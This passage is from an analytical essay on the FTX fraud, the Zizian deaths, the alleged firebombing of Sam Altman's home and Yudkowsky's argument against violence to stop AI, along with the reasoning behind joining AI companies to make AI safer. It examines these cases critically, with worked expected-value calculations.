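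The most direct evidence of how Bankman-Fried thought about moral rules came from Ellison, an effective altruist who had at times been his girlfriend. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds didn't work. She said he believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility. She also said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal, and that when she joined Alameda, she wouldn't have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets.

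This is naive consequentialism, which Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and MacAskill had all warned against. Ellison, who was later sentenced to two years in prison, had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a light sentence, so she had a motive to blame Bankman-Fried. But her account fits what he had written as a student, long before the fraud. It shows that a rule against stealing would have carried little moral weight with him, but not that he took the deposits because he had calculated that this would do the most good.

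### Double or nothing with the Earth

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried on his podcast and offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the new Earth really was as valuable as the old one and didn't interact with it. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until nothing was left. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

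Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 and the chance that anything survives by 0.51. After *n* rounds, the expected value is 1.02ⁿ Earths and the chance that anything survives is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Earths if every round is won | Chance of winning them all | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 1 in 400 trillion | 2.69 |

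Someone who maximises expected value will therefore prefer ten rounds to none, although they will destroy everything 99.88% of the time.

Altruists have a better reason than most people to think this way about money. A second million dollars usually improves the owner's life much less than the first did, so it makes sense to be cautious about risking the first to win the second. But if malaria nets save a life for $5,500, the second million saves about as many people as the first. A donor with $1 million can save about 182 lives, while a 51% chance of having $2 million, and otherwise nothing, would save about 185 on average. If a thousand such donors each made this bet separately, the luck would mostly cancel out, and their combined $1 billion would very probably become between $960 million and $1.08 billion.

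The reasoning gets worse as the donor gets richer. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's largest prospective funders, and charities were hiring people because of his promises. The best projects can also use only so much money, so his tenth billion would have done less good than his first. Gamblers who want their money to grow as fast as possible over many bets often use the Kelly criterion. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is only 2% of what you have. Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter in 2020 that he would bet much more than the criterion recommends. In an example where the Kelly stake was $10,000 out of $100,000, he said he would bet about $50,000, because an extra dollar would be worth almost as much to him however rich he became.

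Cowen's game has problems that a bet with one's own money doesn't. There is only one Earth, so no other donor's luck can make up for losing it, and the 8 billion people on it haven't agreed to play. Another round always has a higher expected value than stopping, so someone who maximizes expected value will keep playing until they lose everything. A longtermist can defend playing any particular number of rounds but can't say which number is best.

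In real life, losing also costs more than the stake. Suppose that a lost bet does further harm worth a fraction *h* of the original stake. The bet is then worth taking only if

0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × h > 1, so h < 0.041

Someone who maximises expected value should refuse a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning if a loss would do further damage worth even 5% of the stake. FTX's failure hurt customers and charities, and damaged the reputation of every cause Bankman-Fried had supported. A careful utilitarian would have needed much better odds than 51%, even before considering that the money wasn't Bankman-Fried's.

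Plenty of honest philosophers would give the same answer in a seminar that Bankman-Fried gave Cowen, so it is not an admission of fraud. But Ellison testified that he also talked this way outside interviews, and that he said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads would make it more than twice as good. Kaplan referred to this at sentencing. Ellison's testimony is good evidence of how Bankman-Fried thought about risk, but weaker evidence of why he broke the law.

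### Greed, bad records and an appetite for risk

Ordinary greed could explain a lot of what Bankman-Fried did. Effective altruists had often repeated the story that he lived modestly, but Torres points to private jets, a $35 million penthouse and about $300 million of property in the Bahamas. Prosecutors said that more than $100 million of customers' money went to political campaigns. His main longtermist charity, the FTX Future Fund, had committed about $160 million by September 2022. In messages after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether the ethics talk had been mostly a front. He said yes, but added that this wasn't all of it, and later claimed that he had meant corporate public relations. But an altruist who wanted to influence governments would also have spent heavily on politics, so we can't tell from the political spending what he wanted the influence for.

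Bankman-Fried preferred to blame bad accounting. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier managed the remains of Enron, told the court he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Michael Lewis describes an early case in *Going Infinite* (2023). In 2018 Alameda lost track of about $4 million of a cryptocurrency called Ripple. Bankman-Fried thought there was an 80% chance it would turn up, so he wanted to count 80% of its value as money Alameda still had. A colleague objected that if it never turned up, investors would say Alameda had lied to them.

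The Ripple did turn up. The story suggests that Bankman-Fried's accounting and his philosophy weren't entirely separate, since he was using a probability estimate where investors expected a record of what the firm held. But confusion can't explain seven balance sheets, or the change to FTX's software that let Alameda's account go below zero. A programmer made that change in July 2019, on the same day that Bankman-Fried told a customer on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's".

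His temperament may have come before his philosophy. Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried regretted having made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". Someone who already loves risk will be strongly drawn to a theory that recommends it, and might have behaved the same way without the theory. Nobody was in a position to stop him. FTX had no effective board, and professional investors put in nearly $2 billion without insisting on one. Utilitarianism is also clearly not necessary for this sort of crime. In the same years, two other cryptocurrency founders, Alex Mashinsky of the lender Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform, committed large frauds to which they later pleaded guilty, and neither was known as an effective altruist.

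Evidence from before the crime would best distinguish these explanations. A private note from 2021 or 2022 in which Bankman-Fried weighed the good he could do with the deposits against the harm to customers would strongly support the critics, but the trial produced nothing so explicit. The closest thing may be an analysis that Ellison said she made in 2021, when he wanted to put another $3 billion into investments. She found that in a bad market Alameda wouldn't be able to repay its lenders without using customers' money, but he went ahead anyway. This rules out innocent confusion about the danger, but he could have ignored her out of either greed or reckless altruism.

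Bankman-Fried also acted on his philosophy when it required personal sacrifice. In his early twenties, before he was famous, he gave away much of his salary at Jane Street, which is hard to explain if his altruism was always a pose. By 2022, following his philosophy mostly meant doing what he wanted to do anyway, which was to keep control and take bigger risks.

MacAskill concluded in 2024 that the fraud probably wasn't a calculated decision to do wrong for the greater good. He cited the business scholar Eugene Soltes, who interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that they had seldom weighed the costs and benefits. A sensible calculation would also have shown that the fraud was a terrible risk for effective altruism. These points defend the doctrine less well than they seem to, because worried insiders like Yudkowsky predicted that people who give up rules would calculate badly,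 in their own favour, or not at all. If Bankman-Fried had already decided that "don't steal" wasn't a real rule, he could have taken the money under pressure without first weighing the consequences.

### What leaders had heard

In March 2023 the journalist Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that several people had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried from 2018 onwards. In spring 2018 Alameda's management team had tried to remove him, and about half the staff then left. According to the people Alter interviewed, MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky were among those warned that he was dishonest, kept poor records, took reckless risks and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. These warnings concerned the qualities that matter most in someone who looks after other people's money, though they could not have covered stolen deposits at FTX, which didn't exist yet.

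Some leaders seem to have treated the dispute as a falling-out between colleagues. In March 2022 MacAskill tried to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered "Very much so!", according to messages later made public in a lawsuit. Some members had also raised the risks of depending on FTX in essays criticising the movement, but nobody was responsible for following up.

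Karnofsky later wrote that he had had some concerns of his own but had not seen FTX as his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with it. He wished he had reasoned that anyone becoming so closely associated with effective altruism needed looking into, whoever was responsible for the association. His reaction illustrates how a community can know something that none of its members acts on.

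Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud, but the charity didn't publish the full report. Britain's Charity Commission opened an inquiry in January 2023 and concluded that the trustees had acted properly to protect the charity's money after the collapse. Neither result shows whether leaders should have taken the 2018 warnings more seriously, which many members wanted to know.

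### Returning the money and changing the rules

FTX had given money to many charities, and its bankruptcy estate wanted it back. Effective altruists disagreed about whether to cooperate. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued that they should help the estate recover grants. It also discussed a post from the day after the bankruptcy, in which Yudkowsky told people they had no moral duty to return pay for work they had already done. One effective altruist went much further and argued that recipients should return money only if the law required it, because the money would do far more good with them than with the average FTX victim. This argument, made after FTX's collapse and the harm it caused were known, is very close to the reasoning that critics attribute to Bankman-Fried.

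The FTX estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them, according to the *FTX examiner report*. Effective Ventures agreed to pay $26.8 million in a settlement, Robinson announced in *EV updates*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found in the court records that its American arm's share was $22.5 million, all the money that arm had received from FTX in 2022.

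The charity also appointed new chief executives and changed both of its boards, as Zachary Robinson (2024) described in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. MacAskill and Beckstead had left those boards in 2023. The charity then began to split up, so that its projects would become independent organisations with their own legal and financial responsibilities. CEA, which Robinson now leads, was the last to leave. A scandal at one organisation is now less likely to bankrupt the others, but splitting up doesn't settle who should act on a warning about a donor who gives to all of them.

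Effective altruism's leaders revised their views to different degrees. MacAskill and Toby Ord mostly restated earlier positions with more urgency. As FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that he was ashamed if the goodwill his ideas had created had "laundered fraud", and he repeated that effective altruists should reject the idea that the ends justify the means. In a talk to effective altruists in February 2023, Ord contrasted naive utilitarianism with more sophisticated versions and argued that the movement should pay more attention to character.

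Karnofsky, who had warned about maximising two months before the collapse, changed more. He said he would now be less reassuring about the movement's ability to avoid the danger, and that he wanted to make a detailed case against what he called "hard-core utilitarianism". He also admitted that before the collapse he had been coming to think Open Philanthropy should be less cautious and trust its own intuitions more, partly because people at FTX seemed to be doing so well that way. The fraud had made FTX's recklessness look successful, and this had partly misled one of the movement's most careful thinkers.

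### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

The movement faced a smaller test of these lessons in 2026. Manifund is a charity with two full-time staff that helps donors find and fund projects. On 11 September, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) revealed that "Carol", who had been dealing with Manifund's users for two months, was Ellison. She had started a trial on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August.

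Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, said that Ellison had admitted her faults, helped creditors recover their money and served her time. He also thought she was good at the work. She had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. He felt "a keen debt" to the FTX Future Fund, which had given his earlier company its first funding and paid for the retreat that brought him into effective altruism. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her.

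An early commenter called the hire "truly terrible judgment" that would hurt other organisations too. Another pointed out that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had considered anyone else for the job. Chen later explained that his debt to the fund had made him willing to consider someone so unpopular, but that he had hired her for her skills. Even so, hiring an FTX executive is an odd way to repay a debt to the Future Fund. If the fund was spending customers' money, the debt is to the customers. Chen, a customer himself, mentioned that the collapse had harmed users, but he didn't include a debt to them among his reasons.

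Robinson replied for CEA that he believed in second chances, but that people have to earn back the trust of those they harmed. He said that a recent conviction for financial fraud would disqualify anyone from a finance job at CEA. He thought the movement had trusted Bankman-Fried's circle "too easily and too fast", and worried that Manifund was repeating the mistake. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its conferences. Nobody imposed a comparable sanction on Bankman-Fried after 2018.

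Robinson also called the hire a unilateral decision that used up shared trust. Austin Chen accepted CEA's response as reasonable and apologised for making its staff's lives harder, but he estimated that Manifund moved only about $10 million a year, while the whole movement moved between $1 billion and $10 billion. This strengthens Robinson's point, because it means an organisation with 1% of the money or less could affect the reputation of all the rest, which is a small case of the unilateralist's curse.

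The dispute also drew attention to a $500,000 grant that Manifund had received from the Future Fund and mostly passed on to charities. Manifund had offered to return what was left, but was still in court with the FTX estate. Chen said he was considering a large personal donation to help settle the case, and that he would be open to returning the full amount if the community would then accept Ellison's working there. Outside critics saw the affair as insiders taking care of each other. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which has a photograph of Ellison at the top, argues that the movement has become a "playground and safety net" for a privileged few.

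Someone who has served a sentence needs to be able to work, and a programmer whose employer publishes her code and its own accounts is easier to supervise than most. The stronger objection is to the pseudonym. Chen apologised for a "minor deception" but still endorsed it, because people with famous names often work under other ones. Ellison said she hadn't wanted a public announcement before she knew whether she would keep the job. Both reasons are understandable, but the pseudonym kept donors who dealt with Carol that summer from deciding for themselves whether her conviction mattered to them.

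## Violent acts and the dispute over what inspired them

The most serious charge against rationalist and effective-altruist ideas is that they can excuse killing. Critics can cite two cases. In one, a small group broke away from the rationalists, and people connected with it were later involved in six deaths. In the other, someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026. The public record of both cases consists largely of allegations, so it matters who made each one.

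### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a programmer from Alaska who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. LaSota attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that taught rationalist techniques, and gathered a few like-minded friends. They came to believe that the center and Yudkowsky's institute had betrayed their own ideals, and accused both of covering up sexual misconduct and discriminating against trans women.

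In November 2019 LaSota and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the entrance to a retreat where the center was holding a reunion. Police arrested all four. Rationalist organisations shut the group out, and some people in the community published warnings about it.

The first of the six deaths came three years later.

| When and where | Who died | What happened, or what prosecutors allege |
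|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group | Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her. Prosecutors say tenants had attacked him with a sword and knives. |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, parents of an associate | Someone shot them at home. |
| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Someone stabbed him before he could testify about the first attack. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murder. |
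| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate | They died in a shootout at a traffic stop. Prosecutors charged Teresa Youngblut with Maland's murder. |

Two of the six dead were the group's own associates. Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025, and she faced state trespassing, gun and drug charges. She also faces a federal gun prosecution there, in which she will represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. That case does not concern any of the deaths. News reports usually describe the group as "linked to six deaths", which is not a finding against its alleged leader.

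### What LaSota taught

LaSota set out her beliefs on a blog called *Sinceriously*. She believed that the two halves of a person's brain can be separate people with different values, and that very few people are good in both halves. She also considered killing animals for food murder, and by that standard most people around her were accomplices to an atrocity.

LaSota's most distinctive idea came from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory on which you should choose as if your choice also determined what anyone who can predict you expects you to do. If people know that you never pay blackmailers, for example, nobody gains by blackmailing you. LaSota concluded that you should never give in to a threat, and should resist whatever the consequences.

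The reasoning works only if the policy deters nearly everyone. Suppose that giving in to a demand costs you 1 and fighting over it costs you 100. If you always fight, and your reputation deters a fraction *d* of the demands that people would otherwise make, your average cost per demand is

100 × (1 − d)

This is less than 1 only if *d* is above 99%. LaSota applied an argument about agents who can predict each other to people who couldn't predict her at all. A landlord who is owed rent has probably never heard of the policy, and a police officer who has heard of it will bring more officers, so the policy will mostly produce fights.

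Rationalists did supply some of this material, but the belief about brain halves seems to have been the group's own, and many people who have never heard of decision theory consider killing animals for meat to be murder. The deaths also fit the critics' main argument badly. Torres and Crary fear that someone will kill to protect an astronomical number of future people. Prosecutors describe a dispute with a landlord, the killing of a witness and a shootout at a traffic stop, none of which would have made human extinction less likely.

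### Isolation, stakes and arguments followed to the end

Doctrine alone doesn't explain the violence well, because thousands of people read the same blogs and stayed peaceful. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, looked for a social explanation in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 essay for Asterisk. Brennan compared the Zizians with other small rationalist groups that had gone wrong, including Leverage Research, whose staff spent much of their time probing each other's psychology.

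Isolation is part of Brennan's answer. People who live and work together and have no other close friends lose the outsiders who would tell them that an idea is mad. The Zizians lived on boats and later in trucks on Lind's land. Rationalist organisations protected their other members by shutting the group out, but this also cut LaSota off from some of the last people who might have argued with her in terms she respected.

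High stakes make the isolation worse. If a dozen people believe their work may decide whether humanity survives, a member who wants a weekend off, or wants to leave, seems to be betraying everyone on Earth, and ordinary complaints about how a leader treats people seem petty. Many cults have believed that the world was about to end. Their leaders usually had to persuade new members of this, but someone who recruits people already worried about AI does not.

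Rationalists also admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on an argument they can't refute. Most people who reach a horrifying conclusion don't act on it. Effective altruists call this "getting off the train to Crazy Town", and it looks like intellectual cowardice to someone who prizes consistency. A group that has already rejected everyone else's sense of what is normal has no standard left for deciding when to stop following an argument.

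Brennan's account is persuasive, but it relies on groups that Brennan chose because they had gone wrong. Many rationalists share houses and employers and believe the stakes are enormous, yet live quite happily. To learn how dangerous that combination is, someone would have to count those households too.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The second case directly involves the fear of extinction. At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate alight. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. Security staff said he had hit the glass doors with a chair and told them he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Nobody was hurt.

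Most of what the public knows about his beliefs comes from the federal complaint. According to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying a document that discussed the risk AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction". He allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show he was sincere. Prosecutors say the document also listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

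His known contact with organised campaigners was slight. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, said he had no role in it. He had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on the dangers of AI, both condemned the attack.

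He faces eight state charges. Two are for attempted murder, because prosecutors say he tried to kill both Altman and a security guard. The charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. In a complaint dated 13 April, the Department of Justice (2026) added federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

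His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. She attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" (Newsday, 2026). His lawyers said he was on the autism spectrum, and Ward called the case "a property crime, at best", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. She also said he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis.

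The prosecutor replied that Moreno-Gama had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun, drive to California and buy kerosene. Judge Kenneth Wine refused bail. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but found clear and convincing evidence that he was dangerous. The ruling addressed public safety before trial and did not decide whether he was guilty.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have been a co-conspirator, though the call is weak evidence of that. On 8 July the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which in California means treatment in place of prosecution, but the defence said it wasn't seeking this for now. ABC7 San Francisco's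 *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer described him as acutely psychotic at the time of the attack, and that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Both sides have reasons to simplify. Prosecutors need to prove intent and can cite a written manifesto as evidence, while the defence needs to show illness and would prefer to treat the manifesto as a symptom. Both accounts can be partly true, since a psychotic person can plan for weeks and usually draws the content of a delusion from what they have been reading and hearing. If he was psychotic, it is an open question whether he would have attacked somebody for a different reason had nobody warned about AI, and no court is likely to answer it.

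### Does a high probability of extinction make violence rational?

Some critics think the attack followed from the warnings. Alexander Campbell's *The Rational Conclusion* argues that if people really believe AI will probably kill everyone, violence against those who build it is the rational thing to do. Critics can use this argument to claim that the warnings incite murder, or to taunt people who issue the warnings but stay peaceful by saying they can't believe them.

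The argument clearly applies to anyone who decides by expected value alone. For someone who sees a 90% risk that everyone will die, the expected toll is 7.2 billion of the 8 billion people now alive. One executive's life looks very small by comparison, even without counting future generations.

But 7.2 billion is the size of the danger, not the benefit of an attack. The number of lives that an attack can be expected to save is

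8 billion × (risk without the attack − risk with it)

If the risk of extinction is 90% with or without the attack, the attack saves nobody. If it turns the public against safety campaigners and raises the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it adds 800,000 expected deaths. To justify the attack, someone would have to show that violence would lower the risk, and by more than anything peaceful the attacker could have done instead. A high probability of extinction doesn't show this, and it makes being wrong about it more harmful.

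The argument also omits the premise that no moral constraint forbids the killing even if it would help. Most people who worry about AI reject that premise, at least in public.

Campbell's argument does identify a real weakness, though. A lonely or frightened person who has dropped moral constraints, and who guesses that an attack would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, will think he is saving 800,000 people. A small mistake about politics is then enough to make murder seem heroic to him, although his belief about extinction doesn't justify it.

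### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2026) answered the argument within days of the attack, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He accepts that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone but argues that individual violence would not help prevent this. Many people are racing to build such AI, he says, and each is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would fire and replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips. If the researcher about to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

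He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success counts. Stopping one coal-fired power station keeps its carbon dioxide out of the air, but he argues that stopping 5% of AI research would save nobody and only delay everyone's death a little. In his view, a ban has to work everywhere, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in Texas too, and only states acting together could impose one. He wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

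Yudkowsky acknowledges that laws rest on force, but he argues that good laws make that force predictable, so people can learn the rules and avoid it. A lone attacker's violence follows no rules that people could learn, which is why it frightens those who have done nothing wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that Altman should have to fear only the ordinary force of his country, state, county and city, not "fire in the night".

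His favorite comparison is with nuclear weapons. In 1945 many people thought that if every country got the bomb, a catastrophic war would follow. Attacking the owners of uranium mines wouldn't have stopped the bomb from spreading, so they instead spent decades building a system of treaties and inspections, which slowed the spread considerably. This is a good answer to the taunt that peaceful people can't really be afraid.

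### The airstrike remark

Critics had accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence ever since he wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". People often misquoted this as a call to bomb data centres. He objects that he was plainly describing how states would enforce a treaty, which the wording supports, and that an individual with a truck bomb would not be enforcing one.

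Yudkowsky also says critics fabricated a quotation about "nuking datacenters". A reader pointed out that on a podcast in February 2023, Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of chips. The reader added that Yudkowsky had been speaking off the cuff and had since withdrawn the remark. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky treats the taboo on using nuclear weapons first as one of humanity's great achievements.

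The policy itself is still drastic. Yudkowsky considers what should happen if North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, built a secret data centre and ignored every warning. He would have the other powers destroy it with conventional weapons and accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. North Korea's leader might be able to predict and avoid that force, but a technician in the building couldn't, and neither could a family in Seoul if the retaliation came. A state that never signed the treaty also hasn't accepted it as law. In his view the stakes here do justify killing, and Torres and Crary can fairly cite this. But many governments would reason the same way about a hostile state's first nuclear weapon, so people who don't share his philosophy could reach the same conclusion.

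Two readers raised a different objection to the distinction. One said that state force isn't always predictable, and gave the example of Parliament taking up arms against Charles I because he was violating England's own rules. The other, who lives in Russia, wrote that laws there are meant to make everyone a criminal, so obeying them can't protect you. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states that work well, but a worldwide treaty would need to include some that don't.

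### Would violence really achieve nothing?

Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than it needs to be. He allows that losing a key researcher might delay things by a few months. One reader, who was arguing for local laws and not for violence, said a few months could matter if people used them to pass a treaty or make progress on safety. Another pointed out that "it doesn't help at all" is a different claim from "it does less good than peaceful methods", and that someone tempted by violence may notice if the first is an exaggeration.

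Suppose the delay caused by an attack raises the chance of a treaty by a tenth of a percentage point, while public disgust at the attack lowers it by one point. The attack then hurts the cause overall, even though it achieved the delay. Yudkowsky believes the effect of public disgust is much larger than the effect of the delay, and mentions statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least where the police function.

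Readers asked for the statistics. One who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest doesn't, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. This reader found no decent direct evidence about mostly peaceful movements with a few violent members, which is the situation here. Others suspected that academics are reluctant to publish findings that violence works, or that victorious violent groups rewrite their own history. The evidence favours Yudkowsky, but he sounds more certain than it justifies.

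His analogy is also less persuasive than it could be. He compares attacking AI executives to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't cure the child however certain the diagnosis was. A reader replied that an attacker wouldn't recognise himself in this, because Altman has some influence on AI and puppies have none on cancer. The reader suggested comparing the attacker instead to a man who kills cigarette smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from returning. That man is right that smoking is connected to cancer but wrong about what would help her.

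The accused allegedly wrote that he had to lead by example. If he did, he may have hoped to inspire others or prove how serious the danger was, not only to remove one executive. Showing that Altman is replaceable doesn't address those other motives. One reader thought an attack could work as a signal, as a hunger strike does. But people respect hunger strikers partly because they hurt only themselves, while throwing a firebomb mostly signals that the thrower is dangerous.

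### "It would not work" and "it is wrong"

Many people had the more basic complaint that objecting to firebombing a house because it wouldn't stop AI makes it sound as if firebombing would be fine if it did. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reported that when people raised this with Yudkowsky on Twitter, he denied having said that and linked to his 2008 essay on why people shouldn't trust themselves to break moral rules for a good end.

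The reader was still dissatisfied. Most people expect to hear that terrorism is wrong, and when they instead read several thousand words on why it is ineffective, they suspect that the writer has abandoned ordinary morality and might be argued into anything. The reader suggested that people who insist terrorism is still wrong might mean that ordinary goodness applies even at the end of the world, since that is when people most need to trust each other. But the reader wasn't confident that this was true, and wanted somebody to set out which parts of the case are sound and which are still unclear.

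Yudkowsky focused on whether violence would work because, he wrote, some people would find an appeal to his side's good morals unconvincing, whereas "it would not work" is an answer for everyone. Someone who has already decided that survival matters more than morality won't listen to a moral appeal, but might listen to an argument that his violence would help the AI companies. Yudkowsky noted that some supporters of rapid AI development had been publicly taunting safety campaigners for not turning violent, which he argued they would hardly do if they thought violence would hurt their own side.

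At least one reader drew the conclusion he was trying to prevent. This person wrote that any action is legitimate if it really lowers the chance of doom, including killing those responsible, but added that violence might not be the right answer now. Other users voted the comment down heavily, and one replied that attacks would weaken the safety teams inside AI companies and make a treaty harder to get. This was again an argument that violence is ineffective, and it did not rebut the first reader's principle.

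Yudkowsky's position therefore needs both the argument that violence is ineffective and the 2008 rule. The argument depends on the present state of the AI industry, and it could fail if one company pulled far ahead and its people became harder to replace. The rule is meant to hold even then, because someone who believes he has found the exception is probably mistaken. Yet Yudkowsky declined to condemn Haukelid, the Norwegian saboteur whose bomb killed innocent passengers, so he seems to allow exceptions in a war. A reader who thinks of the race to build AI as a war needs to be told plainly that it isn't one, and the 2026 essay doesn't say so in those words.

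### How much two cases can show

People steeped in rationalist ideas have ended up in a violent group, and a fear of extinction very probably shaped what one troubled young man wrote. These two cases prove that such things can happen, but we can't infer from them how often they happen, or whether they happen more than they would among similar people with other beliefs.

Suppose that 10,000 people belonged to the rationalist community for ten years, or 100,000 person-years. The United States has roughly 5.5 killings a year for every 100,000 people, so we would expect a random group of Americans that size to commit five or six killings over the decade. The Zizian cases include four dead who weren't the group's own associates. Even if Zizians killed all four, that would be slightly below average. But rationalists are mostly well educated and fairly well off, and people like that commit far fewer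 murders. If their expected rate were a tenth of the national one, four killings would be about seven times the expected number.

The deaths are also not independent, since they all involve the same few people. It would be fairer to count the Zizians as one event, and nobody can estimate a rate from one event. Any rate would also depend on who counts as a member. Rationalists had shut LaSota out three years before the first death. Critics who count former members among the killers must also count all the peaceful former members in the total, and nobody has a list of them.

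The same problem is worse for the attack on Altman's home. If 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, as the Politico poll found, more than 150 million adults share some version of the belief. One alleged attacker is a tiny fraction of that group. But most of those people rarely think about the risk, and the relevant group is the much smaller number who consider extinction likely and dwell on it. A useful study would estimate the size of that smaller group and compare its rate of attacks with those of animal-rights, environmental and anti-abortion activists, some of whom also believe they are watching a mass killing. It would need to compare people of the same age and sex, with similar histories of mental illness.

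Even if the belief multiplied the risk of violence by ten, nearly everyone who held it would be harmless. This makes it hard for campaigners to spot the next attacker, as people ask them to do after an attack. Suppose one in 100,000 people on a campaign's forums is dangerous, and moderators can identify 90% of the dangerous people while wrongly suspecting only 1% of the rest. They would report about 1,100 harmless people for every attacker they found. PauseAI's moderators had 34 messages to judge from and had flagged one.

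## Building AI in order to make it safer

Far more people who fear that AI will kill everyone have gone to work for AI companies than have attacked one. Their work is legal, and many of them took the job because of that fear. Some rationalists and effective altruists find this the most troubling case, because a mistake in building AI could kill far more people than any fraud or firebombing.

### The argument for a careful developer

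People who found, fund or join these companies usually argue as follows:

1. Someone will soon build extremely capable AI, whatever any one company does.
2. A leading company that takes the danger seriously can make other companies' AI safer as well as its own.
3. This does more good than the company does harm by speeding up the race.
4. No moral constraint forbids taking part.
5. So it is right to found, fund or join such a company.

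The claim about constraints is moral. Alexander tried out his tests for a deontological bar and concluded that nobody is crossing one here for now. The claims about rivals, safety and speed are empirical, but nobody can test them by rerunning the past decade without the company.

A company can make AI safer and still raise the risk, because it may also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose its methods and example remove *s* percentage points of risk, it brings dangerous AI forward by *t* years, and each extra year of preparation would have removed *c* points. It lowers the overall risk only if

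s > c × t

Suppose a year of preparation lowers the risk that AI kills everyone by 4 percentage points, and a company that builds AI to make it safer brings dangerous AI forward by six months. The company's safety work must then lower the risk by more than 2 points to do any good. If it lowers the risk by 3 points, the company saves 80 million expected lives among the 8 billion people now alive, but if it lowers the risk by only 1 point, the company causes 80 million expected deaths. Nobody can measure risk that precisely, and anyone who wants to do this work has a motive to overestimate how much safer they make AI and underestimate how much they speed it up.

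The belief that "someone will build it anyway" is equally convenient. A utilitarian would use the same reasoning to tell George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, to take the weapons job. The belief can also be self-fulfilling, because five companies can each keep building because they correctly expect the other four to do so.

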